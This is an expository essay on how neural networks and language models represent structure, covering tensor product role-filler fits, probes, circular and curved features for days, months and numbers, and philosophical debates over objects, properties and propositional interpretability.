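For a fixed role, the formula with W included multiplies the filler by a matrix. In the slots discussed earlier, a network also transforms each item by its own matrix before adding, so the slots are the same scheme in different notation. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major proposals of this family are special cases of the formula. A good fit therefore shows that a network uses some member of the family, but not which one.

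### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary trained networks have come to use the formula without being designed to. In their method, DISCOVER, they first guess what the roles are. For a network that reverses lists of letters, the guess might be that each letter's role is its position counted from both ends, so that Q in "Q M Z" is first from the left and third from the right. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output for each list is as close as possible to the network's own vector for that list. Finally, they replace the network's vector with the formula's and run the rest of the network. If the output is still "Z M Q", the formula has captured the information that the rest of the network uses to reverse the list.

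They first did this with ten copies of a recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time and keeps a single running vector. Even in the worst copy, the output was right for 99.98% of new lists. The formula did very badly when it gave every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum of features. With distinct roles, the formula also worked for three other kinds of network and two other tasks, with average accuracy of at least 97% in every combination.

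More roles did not guarantee a better fit. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles and always did worse than the scheme that counts from both ends, which had 21. The network's task mattered more than the number of roles. A plain sum fitted reasonably well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The view that activations hold only a set of features may therefore be roughly right for networks whose task requires nothing more.

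The researchers then tested seven language models, including versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at its end. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder worked perfectly on the formula's imitations of these vectors, with subject, verb and object as the roles. For more varied sentences, using each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence as its role worked better than using its grammatical position. But this experiment can't show that the language models use the structure, since the decoder was a new network.

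The experiment with GPT-OSS addressed this with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. The researchers replaced the vectors for every token in the part of the prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. The best role scheme, which the researchers wrote by hand for each kind of task, assumed that each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones, each with its own role.

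They also edited single pairs by subtracting the formula's term for one pair and adding its term for another. GPT-OSS gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject worked 95.8% of the time, even though one of the verbs then had to change from singular to plural.

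When the researchers edited only the word's own vector, and not its traces in later tokens, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure over many tokens.

One might suspect that these edits only shift words along the line. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

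The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.

The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both, they moved "popular" from fifth word to eighth, so that it described the librarian. The change in word position is the same in both sentences, but the change in grammatical position differs. An edit built for one sentence should therefore work on the other only if GPT-OSS tracks word order alone. For sentences like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. With relative clauses the difference was less clear, and the mismatched edit sometimes worked in more than half of cases. GPT-OSS clearly tracks grammatical structure, though word order may contribute in the harder sentences.

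### Pairs that the formula has never seen

All of these results are compatible with the network storing "cats as subject" as a single unit, unrelated to "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues showed this by building a network that used a random, unrelated vector for each pair of letter and position. DISCOVER still fitted it well, because with enough numbers in its role and filler vectors, the formula can reproduce an arbitrary vector for every pair.

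The test with "scientist", which never appeared as a subject in the sentences used for fitting, was designed to rule this out. McCoy and colleagues ran this kind of test on nearly all their networks and calculated how well the formula could do if the pairs had no shared parts. Suppose a list has six letters, and three of them are in positions where they never appeared in the fitting data. The formula can place the other three, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the remaining letters, so a guess is right one time in six. For n new pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

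Almost all the networks beat this baseline, many by a wide margin. The researchers had to add a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In a trial on the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy with five new pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it, against a baseline of under 1%. DISCOVER failed completely on new pairs in the network with random vectors, so the penalty does not make it find shared parts where there are none.

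Arithmetic was the exception among GPT-OSS's tasks. On the examples used to set the strength of the penalty, accuracy with two new pairs was 43%, below the baseline of 50%, while the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. The formula therefore fails the most important test on arithmetic, although it reproduced GPT-OSS's behaviour on pairs included in the fit. These problems have only ten digits and three positions, so GPT-OSS may be able to use a separate pattern for each pair. The failure could also come from noise in the fit.

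Even where the formula succeeds, it doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why a mind that can think one thought can also think its rearrangement. The researchers withheld pairs from the formula but not from the network, so the formula's success doesn't show that the network can handle new combinations. In earlier studies that did withhold combinations from networks, the networks often did badly. For example, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject made many errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build its representations out of shared parts only for combinations it has seen in training. Such a network would have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for but still couldn't handle rearrangements that were missing from its training.

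### Analogies, probes and dictionaries from one formula

If the formula is right, it should also explain why simpler methods work. Zhang and McCoy derive several of them from it. Take two sentences that differ only in their subject, "the actor will see the chef" and "the linguist will see the chef". When we subtract one vector from the other, b and the terms for the verb and the object cancel, which leaves:

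W((f_actor − f_linguist) ⊗ r_subject)

The difference is the same whatever the rest of the sentence is, so analogies like the one with king and queen should hold between whole sentences.

We can also derive a linear probe for the subject. We approximately undo W, unbind with the vector for the subject role, and compare the result with the filler vector for each word. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single set of weights. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way, without training them as classifiers, and the probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors and differ only in the unbinding step, and nobody could see this from two separately trained probes.

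They built sparse autoencoders with one unit for each pair of word and role, such as actor as subject. These accounted for 92–99% of the variation in the vectors, slightly less than trained autoencoders in most cases. On this account, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are two dictionary entries that share a part, but the dictionary cannot show this. Wattenberg and Viégas called such duplicates echo features.

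The derivations do not decide between the two accounts. A network that stored every pair as an unrelated unit would support the same analogies, because the terms for the verb and object would still cancel, and it would also support linear probes for the subject. The accounts differ only in whether a word's different roles are linked, and the main evidence for a link is the test on new pairs. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory version of that test, and the formula generalised. But their sentences all had the same form, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and for some language models the formula may have left up to 40% of the variation in the full-stop vectors unexplained.

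Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, applied a similar approach to the network trained on Othello moves. The usual probes for its board need 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states: empty, current player's or opponent's. The researchers instead trained a probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each state (which they call a colour) and a map from the network's activations to a grid of numbers that binds squares to states. To test whether a square holds an opponent's stone, the probe multiplies the grid by the vector for that square and the vector for "opponent".

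With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, the probe was 99% accurate. It needed 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the usual probes. When the usual probes were compressed to the same size by a standard method, they were only 85% accurate, so the saving comes from separating squares from colours and not just from compression. When the researchers used the probe to change a stone in the network's activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board with almost no errors.

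The vectors for the squares also partly reflected the layout of the board, although the probe was not trained to produce this. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, well above the figure for a probe trained on random codes for the same boards. But the researchers do not claim that the network itself represents the board as pairs of squares and colours. They had to know what structure to look for, and with 64 numbers per square the probe could have stored the 192 directions in a new format.

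### Whether the symbols are eliminated, implemented or approximated

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind, because symbolic descriptions are at best rough summaries. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one at a lower level. In 1988, Smolensky defended an intermediate position, which he called limitivism. On his view, networks come closer to symbol systems as some quantity, perhaps the amount of training or noise, approaches a limit, but real networks are only approximately symbolic.

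The results are hard for eliminativists to explain. If the pairs were only a convenient summary, it would be surprising that subtracting one pair and adding another changes GPT-OSS's answers in the predicted way. However, the formula describes the vectors, not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow.

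McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism over implementation, partly because their edits worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because an edit can also fail if the researchers guessed the roles slightly wrong or fitted the vectors imprecisely.

McCoy and colleagues' evidence from the full stops is more interesting. The decoder, trained only on vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences perfectly from those vectors and 96% from the formula's imitations of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS has a noisy version of the role-filler structure and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the imitations could also be easier to decode if GPT-OSS encoded the structure exactly and stored other information in the same vector, which the formula would remove.

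### From roles to objects

In the worked example, we chose roles that each belonged to an object, but the roles in the experiments are mostly positions, such as the second number in a sum, the adjective before the object of a sentence, or a square on a board. A network can track positions without representing anything as an object that has properties.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula to lists of nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness", and it worked well. The list pairs "trouble" with the second position, but it doesn't describe trouble, and it can't be true or false. Because the formula also fits lists, its success on sentences can't by itself show that a network represents one thing as having a property.

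Positions also don't indicate which individual is meant. In "The doctor helped the lawyer, and the lawyer thanked the nurse", the word "lawyer" is the object of the first clause and the subject of the second. A logician would write Helped(a, b) and Thanked(b, c), where the repeated b shows that it is the same lawyer. With grammatical roles, the representation contains the filler "lawyer" twice, as it would if there were two lawyers. The converse problem arises when "the spy helped the poet" becomes "the poet was helped by the spy". The spy is no longer the grammatical subject but plays the same part in the event.

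The Othello network is an even clearer case, because stones in Othello change colour but never move, so the network doesn't need to distinguish a stone from its square. Like Strawson's "there is snow there", a grid that records "opponent's" at D4 specifies a feature and a place but no object. Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence of shared parts, but it is no evidence that the network represents stones.

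The Python task comes closest to logic. Its programs define two lists, x and y, and then apply a function to one of them, so GPT-OSS has to work out which list the name refers to, much as a logician has to know what the constant *a* stands for. The researchers could change which variable the function was applied to (96% success) or move a letter from one list to the other (95%). But they assigned the roles by position here as well, so we can't tell whether different mentions of a list share a representation of the list itself in GPT-OSS.

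Philosophers debating the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking uses sentence-like mental representations, have asked what more a representation needs. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties that they expect such a language to have. Its representations have separate constituents, and its roles and fillers keep their identity whatever they combine with. It has predicates that apply to arguments, and logical operators like "not" and "or". Its representations can be used in automatic inference, and they can be abstract, so a symbol can stand for bottles without specifying their shape. The three writers think these properties tend to occur together, and perhaps none is strictly necessary.

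Role-filler structure and predication are separate items on this list. Predication requires that applying a predicate to an argument gives something that can be true or false, and that the representation itself has this predicate-argument structure. A single neuron that is active whenever John smokes would fail the second condition, as the diver's flag does.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that tensor products fail even the requirement about roles and fillers, because the original elements do not survive in the product. In the grid with overlapping roles, for example, the vector for green does not appear among the numbers, and green ⊗ r_a differs from green ⊗ r_b. But the same unbinding procedure recovers the same green from both, and an encoding has separable parts if a fixed calculation can recover each one. Someone asking whether a network is a classical symbol system could reasonably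 require more.

They also propose a stricter test for predication. "That spherical object is red" and "that red object is spherical" attribute the same two properties to the same thing, but they differ in which property picks the thing out and which one the sentence asserts. A tensor product with one role per object can't distinguish the two sentences, because it only adds red and spherical in the same role. The logical formulas Red(a) and Spherical(a) don't distinguish them either. A network could therefore fail this test and still represent the world as objects with properties, even if its representations were not much like sentences.

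The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replied in 2025 with *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. He requires less for a format to count as language-like. It needs only parts that function as subjects and predicates, combinations of these that function as simple sentences, and combinations of simple sentences that function as complex ones. He separates this from the claim that thought is digital, as in an ordinary computer. He argues that neuroscience rules out the digital version, which he calls Classical, and best supports a Nonclassical one. In the Nonclassical version, some neural representations share some of the structure of language, but the brain processes them in its usual, nondigital way.

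Piccinini is writing about brains, so his evidence doesn't establish what GPT-OSS does. His distinction does show that a system can have subjects and predicates even if its vectors are continuous and slightly noisy. The remaining obstacle is that having a grammatical role isn't enough for having a semantic one. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, which suggests that it can use some of the structure of "all gamblers are painters" in reasoning. But the formula describes how GPT-OSS encodes the words of the premises, not the parts of the model where the reasoning happens.

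Research on human vision suggests a more direct test for objects. Psychologists believe that the visual system opens an "object file" for each thing it tracks and stores the thing's properties there as it moves. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite experiments in which people keep track of an object while its properties change, or after forgetting those properties. People also sometimes remember a property correctly but assign it to the wrong object. The representations of an object and of its properties can therefore each survive without the other.

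In a network, the equivalent of the logician's a and b would be a role that stays with one thing while its colour, its position and the words for it all change. The roles in McCoy and colleagues' experiments instead stay with a position while the words in it change. Some language models seem to have vectors that tie a property to a particular thing in a text, and these are better candidates.

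## The view that objects and properties are the wrong units

Feature lists and role-filler pairs both have entries such as green and square, but they differ over whether anything ties those entries to objects. Someone who doubts that the world, or a network's representation of it, divides into objects and properties would reject both. One reason for doubt comes from philosophy and concerns objects. If the world isn't already divided into objects, we shouldn't assume that a network starts from them. The other reason comes from experiments and concerns properties, since networks store some contents, such as the days of the week, on circles and curves instead of along single directions. The two reasons need separate treatment because a network could represent objects but encode their properties on curves, or encode properties along single directions without representing objects at all.

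### Smith on where objects come from

Brian Cantwell Smith, who came to philosophy from computer science, thought that early AI had skipped the hardest part of its task. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that dividing the world into separate objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). He called this achievement registration, meaning making sense of the world in a way that lets one think about it and act in it.

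McCarthy's advice taker illustrates the objection. Before the program could plan a trip to the airport, McCarthy himself had to pick out a desk, a car and a home. His premises may all be true, but the program had no way to derive them from a view of the street.

Smith reached this position after a failed project, which he describes in a 2002 reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reprinted in part in Corazzon's *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects*. In the 1980s Smith tried to classify representations, such as symbols, models and simulations, by how they correspond to what they represent. To do this he had to know which items in the world were objects, which were properties and which were relations, and he found no principled way to decide. Small changes in his answer upset the whole classification. For example, if a river is an object, the blue line that represents it on a map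 works like a name. If there is instead a row of wet places, the line works more like a predicate, and if the river matters only as a border, the line stands for a relation between two countries.

Smith concluded that whether something is an object depends partly on whether some subject treats it as one. On his account, an object is a patch of the world that a subject successfully abstracts from its surroundings, and what counts as success depends on the subject's goals. This doesn't make objects imaginary, and he insisted that some accounts of the world are better than others.

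Dennett asked why we shouldn't assume that particles, tables, mountains and galaxies exist, as science does. Smith answered that this would be circular. If objects result partly from representing, a theory of how representation arises can't start by assuming objects, just as it can't start by assuming meanings.

Smith also doubted that science assumes objects at all. His example was an amoeba *a* that splits into *b* and *c*. Logically, *a* must be identical to *b*, to *c*, or to neither. (It can't be identical to both, because then *b* and *c* would be the same amoeba.) Biologists have no reason to choose among these options. He suggested that scientific laws may deal only in features, like Strawson's "there is snow there", and that objects are a convenience that helps people calculate.

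The amoeba example doesn't support that much. A biologist who says that a population doubles every day is counting amoebae, and counting requires that *b* and *c* be different things. Biologists don't need to know which later amoeba is the earlier one. Smith gives a better example, an ancient redwood he owned with clumps of shoots around its base, some of them fifty feet high. He asked how many trees he had. Even at a single moment, someone counting trunks and someone counting genetically distinct plants would get different numbers, and each number would be right for its purpose.

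Smith mentions fog as another case. A bank of fog has no edge, and when it thins in the middle there may be no fact about whether one bank has become two. Clouds are similar. The problem is worse with liquids. If we pour two glasses of water into a jug, the jug contains both amounts of water but not two objects.

To explain how a subject gets from this to objects, Smith compared the subject to an acrobat who dances around a stage while keeping a torch beam on one spot, which requires constantly turning the torch. In the same way, a subject has an object in view if it can keep track of the object while its own position and internal states change. The role-filler experiments have mostly not tested for this ability.

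Smith also named the inscription error, in which researchers project their own assumptions about objects onto a computer system and then treat those assumptions as discoveries about it. Researchers risk this error when they set up one role per object, fit a formula with those roles and report that the network represents objects. A good defence is to try several role schemes and see whether some fail, as some did in DISCOVER.

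### One inventory, several or none

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often call the set of objects and categories that a system reasons with its ontology. Some of them hope to extract it from a network. This assumes a particular picture of how the network works. If F is the whole network and x the input, then

F(x) = R(O(x))

where O turns the input into an inventory of objects and their properties, and R reasons about the inventory and picks an output.

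Any network fits the formula if R can be anything. In a 32-layer network, O could be the first ten layers and R the other 22, or we could split the layers anywhere else. The claim only has content if R has to resemble reasoning, such as drawing conclusions from sentences or updating probabilities.

Once we add that requirement, there may be no place to cut the network. A network that classifies photographs might detect edges in early layers, textures and parts later, and whole faces later still. The remaining layers do the same kind of arithmetic as the earlier ones, so the network might go on filtering and combining until it reaches an answer, with no point where assembly stops and reasoning takes over. There may also be several places to cut, each with a different inventory, in which case "the network's ontology" doesn't refer to anything in particular.

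Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report a real case of the second kind in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model's vector for the word "August" represents a month. By layer 18, at the end of the question, the model represents the number 14, and only in later layers does it turn this into February. An inventory of what the model represents there at layer 18 would list numbers, although the question and answer are about months.

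This is a problem for anyone who wants to read a single list off a network, but it doesn't show that networks represent no objects. Similarly, a hospital's pharmacy and accounts department keep records with different entries for the same patient, and both records are about that patient.

### Objects made of something finer

The obvious reply to Smith is that a network may build objects out of features, or out of something finer, and still represent objects. Smith would agree with much of this, because he considers representing objects an achievement, and a network could achieve it. His argument is about whether objects or the things they are built from come first.

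Language models may also have a shortcut. Mitchell remarks that human text hands them the world on a silver platter, since the people who wrote it had already divided the world into objects. A model that has read millions of sentences about trees could learn from the grammar that trees can be counted and fog can't. It would then represent objects without having had to find one in a scene. Vision models get less help of this kind, so they are a better test of whether a network can divide the world into objects itself.

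In places, Smith set a much stricter requirement. He held that a system registers an object as an object only if it matters to the system whether it gets the object right, and only if the system also takes itself to be a knower. Mitchell thinks today's chatbots fail this requirement because nothing is at stake for them. They may well fail it, but the requirement concerns understanding and commitment. A network could meet or fail it whatever its activations look like, so it doesn't bear on whether part of an activation vector marks green and square as belonging to *a*.

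A modest form of Smith's argument therefore still holds despite the reply. It gives us reason not to take objects for granted, and to expect that the right way to count them will depend on what the network learned to do, but no reason to think that networks lack objects.

### Days and months on circles

The argument about properties starts from a much narrower target, the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction and can only be stronger or weaker along it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that don't fit this description.

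Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude, for example, can be treated as two ordinary features if they vary independently. A set of dog breeds can also be treated as separate features if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

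A circle is a good example. Number the months from 1 to 12 and place month *m* at

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

February is then at (0.5, 0.87) and October at (0.5, −0.87). If the first number is 0.5, the second has to be 0.87 or −0.87, so the two aren't independent. For most months neither number is zero, so the two numbers aren't alternatives the way the breeds are.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries that pointed roughly the same way. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. On a combined score for irreducibility, the three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The test measures degrees of irreducibility rather than giving a yes or no answer. The researchers couldn't explain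 why they hadn't found more interpretable features.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the point on the circle from one day to another. They set the rest of the word's activation vector to its average, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they also moved the point to positions inside the circle, the angle determined which day Mistral answered with. This is good evidence that the calculation uses the day represented on the circle.

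A circle in the vectors for months or days isn't evidence that a model calculates by going around it, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. Feucht and colleagues found the circle in the vector for the month or day, but not at the point where the model adds the two inputs. When they transferred activations from the prompt "6+8=" into month questions, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it produced 14 or, oddly, 114. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both lead to September. For some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

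### Seven points or a ring

If the circle of days is a real continuum, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match distances between the resulting outputs, and that moving along a curve can steer a model.

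In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) directly tested the points between days on the ring, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed and observed the effect on later layers. When they did this near the output, behaviour changed smoothly. In layer 2, with most of the model's layers still to come, behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

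They also checked whether the gaps represented anything. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen were real but small. They were at most about 6 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The gaps didn't represent uncertainty either. For "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved about a quarter of the way towards the centre.

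So the ring looks like seven points that happen to lie in a circle. Part of the staircase may be due to the seven day names being separate words, since it weakened but didn't vanish when the researchers excluded those words from the output. Days are a poor test of continuity in general. Colour would be a better one, but Gupta and colleagues leave it for later work.

### Numbers on curves, compared along lines

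Earlier work had found that numbers lie on a more elaborate shape, a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. As the number grows, the point goes round the circles and also moves forward along the line. Feucht and colleagues recovered circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 are in the same place on the circle with period 10, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 tells odd from even. The team also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that do the adding, in groups that each handle one period.

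Editing these circles changed the model's answers to questions about months, days and hours, although the researchers had found the circles using only plain sums. They had to make the edits ten times larger, which suggests that the model also relies on something else.

One might expect a model to use the same curves to tell which of two numbers is larger. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, largely ignores them. They gave it prompts of the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". In layer 13 the numbers lie on a curve, but there is one straight direction along which they are roughly in order, and edits along this direction change the answer. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, then brings the first number to the position of the second.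 The result is

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ stretch the number line a little. These are two slots of the kind that Wattenberg and Viégas described. On the resulting plane, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from the rest. Twelve neurons do most of the comparing, at first over limited ranges of numbers and then over the whole range.

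When the researchers transferred activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. It had identified the first number as the larger one in the original prompt, and after the transfer it output whatever number was in that position.

These results cover one model, mostly with two-digit numbers. They show that the straight directions are enough to change the answer, but not that the model would fail without them. Other tasks seem to need the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues contrast their finding with *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in which a model transforms a curve of character counts to decide where to break a line of text.

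*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) examines why a network would represent numbers along a curve if a straight line is enough to compare them. It studies a tiny network that reads numbers from 1 to 1,000 and outputs the largest so far. Suppose the network stored every number *i* as aᵢp, with the same direction p and a length aᵢ that grows with *i*. Comparing numbers would be easy. But to output the largest, the network gives each possible answer *j* a score, aᵢp·Uⱼ, where Uⱼ is a vector for that answer. Changing aᵢ multiplies all the scores by the same amount, so the same answer would always score highest. The network therefore needs something besides length to identify the number.

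The trained network solved this by encoding the order of the numbers along one direction and their identity in the directions perpendicular to it. When the researchers gave one number in a list the order component of a larger number, the network often kept selecting that position after a bigger number had appeared, but it still output the original number. When they swapped the identity component instead, the network output the new number and selected the same positions as before. The identity swap worked at 92% of the relevant positions and the order swap at only 40%, with the failures mostly among numbers that were close together.

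The network has a single attention layer, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in language models. The result also doesn't explain the curvature, because the network could identify the numbers equally if they lay on a straight line that misses the origin.

### Positions encoded by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat random lists of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the list by the vector's length.

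To see how this works, let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The list A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part points towards A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), which points towards B, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). Only (0.01, 0) is left, and the network outputs A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion, because one has to peel off each layer to get at the next.

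They tested the onion scheme by editing one symbol at a time, adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. Networks with 64 units then produced the intended list 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked in these networks, but always worked in networks with 1,024 units. A likely reason is that thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 pairs, and a small network has little room for them. Onion edits also worked 94% of the time in the large networks, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the scheme that the edit assumes.

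In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a recurrent network that repeats English words sound by sound. Later sounds had shorter vectors, as in the onion representation, but the vectors' directions also turned from one position to the next, forming a spiral. Edits that included the turn worked better than edits that changed only the length. Edits failed more often when the result would have broken the sound patterns of English, an effect that experiments with random lists could not have shown.

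The onion is a serious counterexample to the claim that all features are directions, but much less of a problem for the view that networks pair contents with roles. Multiplying each symbol by 1, 0.1 or 0.01 is a tensor product in which every role vector is a single number. The role vectors are therefore multiples of one another, so no weighted sum can separate the symbols, though the peeling procedure can. The representation still has parts, and the network reuses the same A in every position.

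### Properties that have values

Some of the curves may not require a new kind of feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a simple network to compress lists of the words that occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. The lists recorded only which words were present, with no explicit information that months form a cycle, but the network still arranged the months in a circle. January occurs more often near December and February than near August, and a network with limited space saves some by giving related words more similar directions. When the network had more space, the circle disappeared.

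Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that encode whether something is present, such as the word "cat", from features that encode a quantity, such as a city's longitude. A weighted sum can recover the quantity. They trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, and found two directions in its internal representations that encode the cities' coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only those two directions, and to 22% when they removed them.

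The ring of weekdays looks more like seven features, each marking the presence of one day, than like seven values of one property. Neighbouring days have features that point in similar directions, which would explain the ring. It would also explain why no points lie between the days, and why an uncertain representation of Monday is a shorter vector in the Monday direction instead of a point between Monday and Tuesday. The circles that Llama uses for addition are better candidates for values of a property, since the model seems to calculate with them.

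It is also unclear how much of what language models represent is curved. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) separates straight from curved content by how the vectors move. When a feature that is a direction gets stronger, its vector moves along the line it already lies on. A point travelling around a circle centred on the origin moves at right angles to its own vector. In three language models, most of the interpretable content was straight, with exceptions in tasks known to involve curves. But the paper's measure of what is interpretable is itself a linear approximation of the model, so it may favour straight features.

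Single directions seem too simple for steering. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and years. Flat regions of several dimensions worked more reliably than single directions, largely because they didn't have to pass through the origin. Curves did about as well as the best flat methods when the values had an order. No method consistently beat prompting the model.

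Even if many features are curves, they can still represent properties, because properties often come in degrees or have many values. In first-order logic, we can write hue(a) = 120 as easily as Green(a), using a function symbol that takes an object and returns a value. Dates work the same way. Unlike separate predicates, the circle also rules out an event happening entirely in February and entirely in October, because a point can be in only one place.

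This has a cost, which makes objects more important. Suppose one vector has to record a wedding in February and a funeral in October. If the months were separate features, the sum would at least show that both were present. On the circle, the sum is

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

which is exactly the point for December. A network that stores values on curves therefore has an even greater need to record whose value each one is.

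A month can be a property of a wedding whether a network represents months on a circle or on a line. The argument about properties therefore fails to establish that properties are the wrong units. It does refute the claim that every property is a single direction, and researchers who search only for directions will miss some properties or break them into pieces.

The circles do give Smith a good example. In "the wedding is in August", a logician would probably treat August as a property of the wedding. In "six months after August", August is an object to count from, and February is defined by its relation to it. The model's vector for "August" may lie on the same circle in both cases, so the circle alone can't show whether the vector represents a property or an object. The same difficulty ended Smith's project in the 1980s, when he could not say which items were objects and which were properties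 until he knew what someone was doing with them.

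## The view that models should be read in propositions

We can't tell whether "August" stands for a property or an object without the rest of the sentence, so perhaps researchers should start from what whole sentences mean. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositions, such as that the wedding is in August. He wants to know which propositions a system represents, and whether it believes them, wants them to be true or has some other attitude to them.

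### Why a list of concepts is not enough

If an interpretability tool shows that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out. Detecting *not* as well may not settle which. "Warn humans, don't kill them" and "kill humans, don't warn them" involve the same four concepts, so we would also need to know which verb the "not" applies to. The green square and the blue circle raise the same problem, with a colour instead of a logical operator.

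Even if we knew the whole proposition, we wouldn't know the system's attitude to it. A system that believes an earthquake has happened is different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. A system can also give a proposition a probability, or merely suppose it. For example, someone can suppose that it is raining and conclude that if it is raining the match will be off, without ever believing that it is raining. First-order logic has no notation for these differences, since Green(a) is the same formula whether somebody believes it, hopes for it or supposes it.

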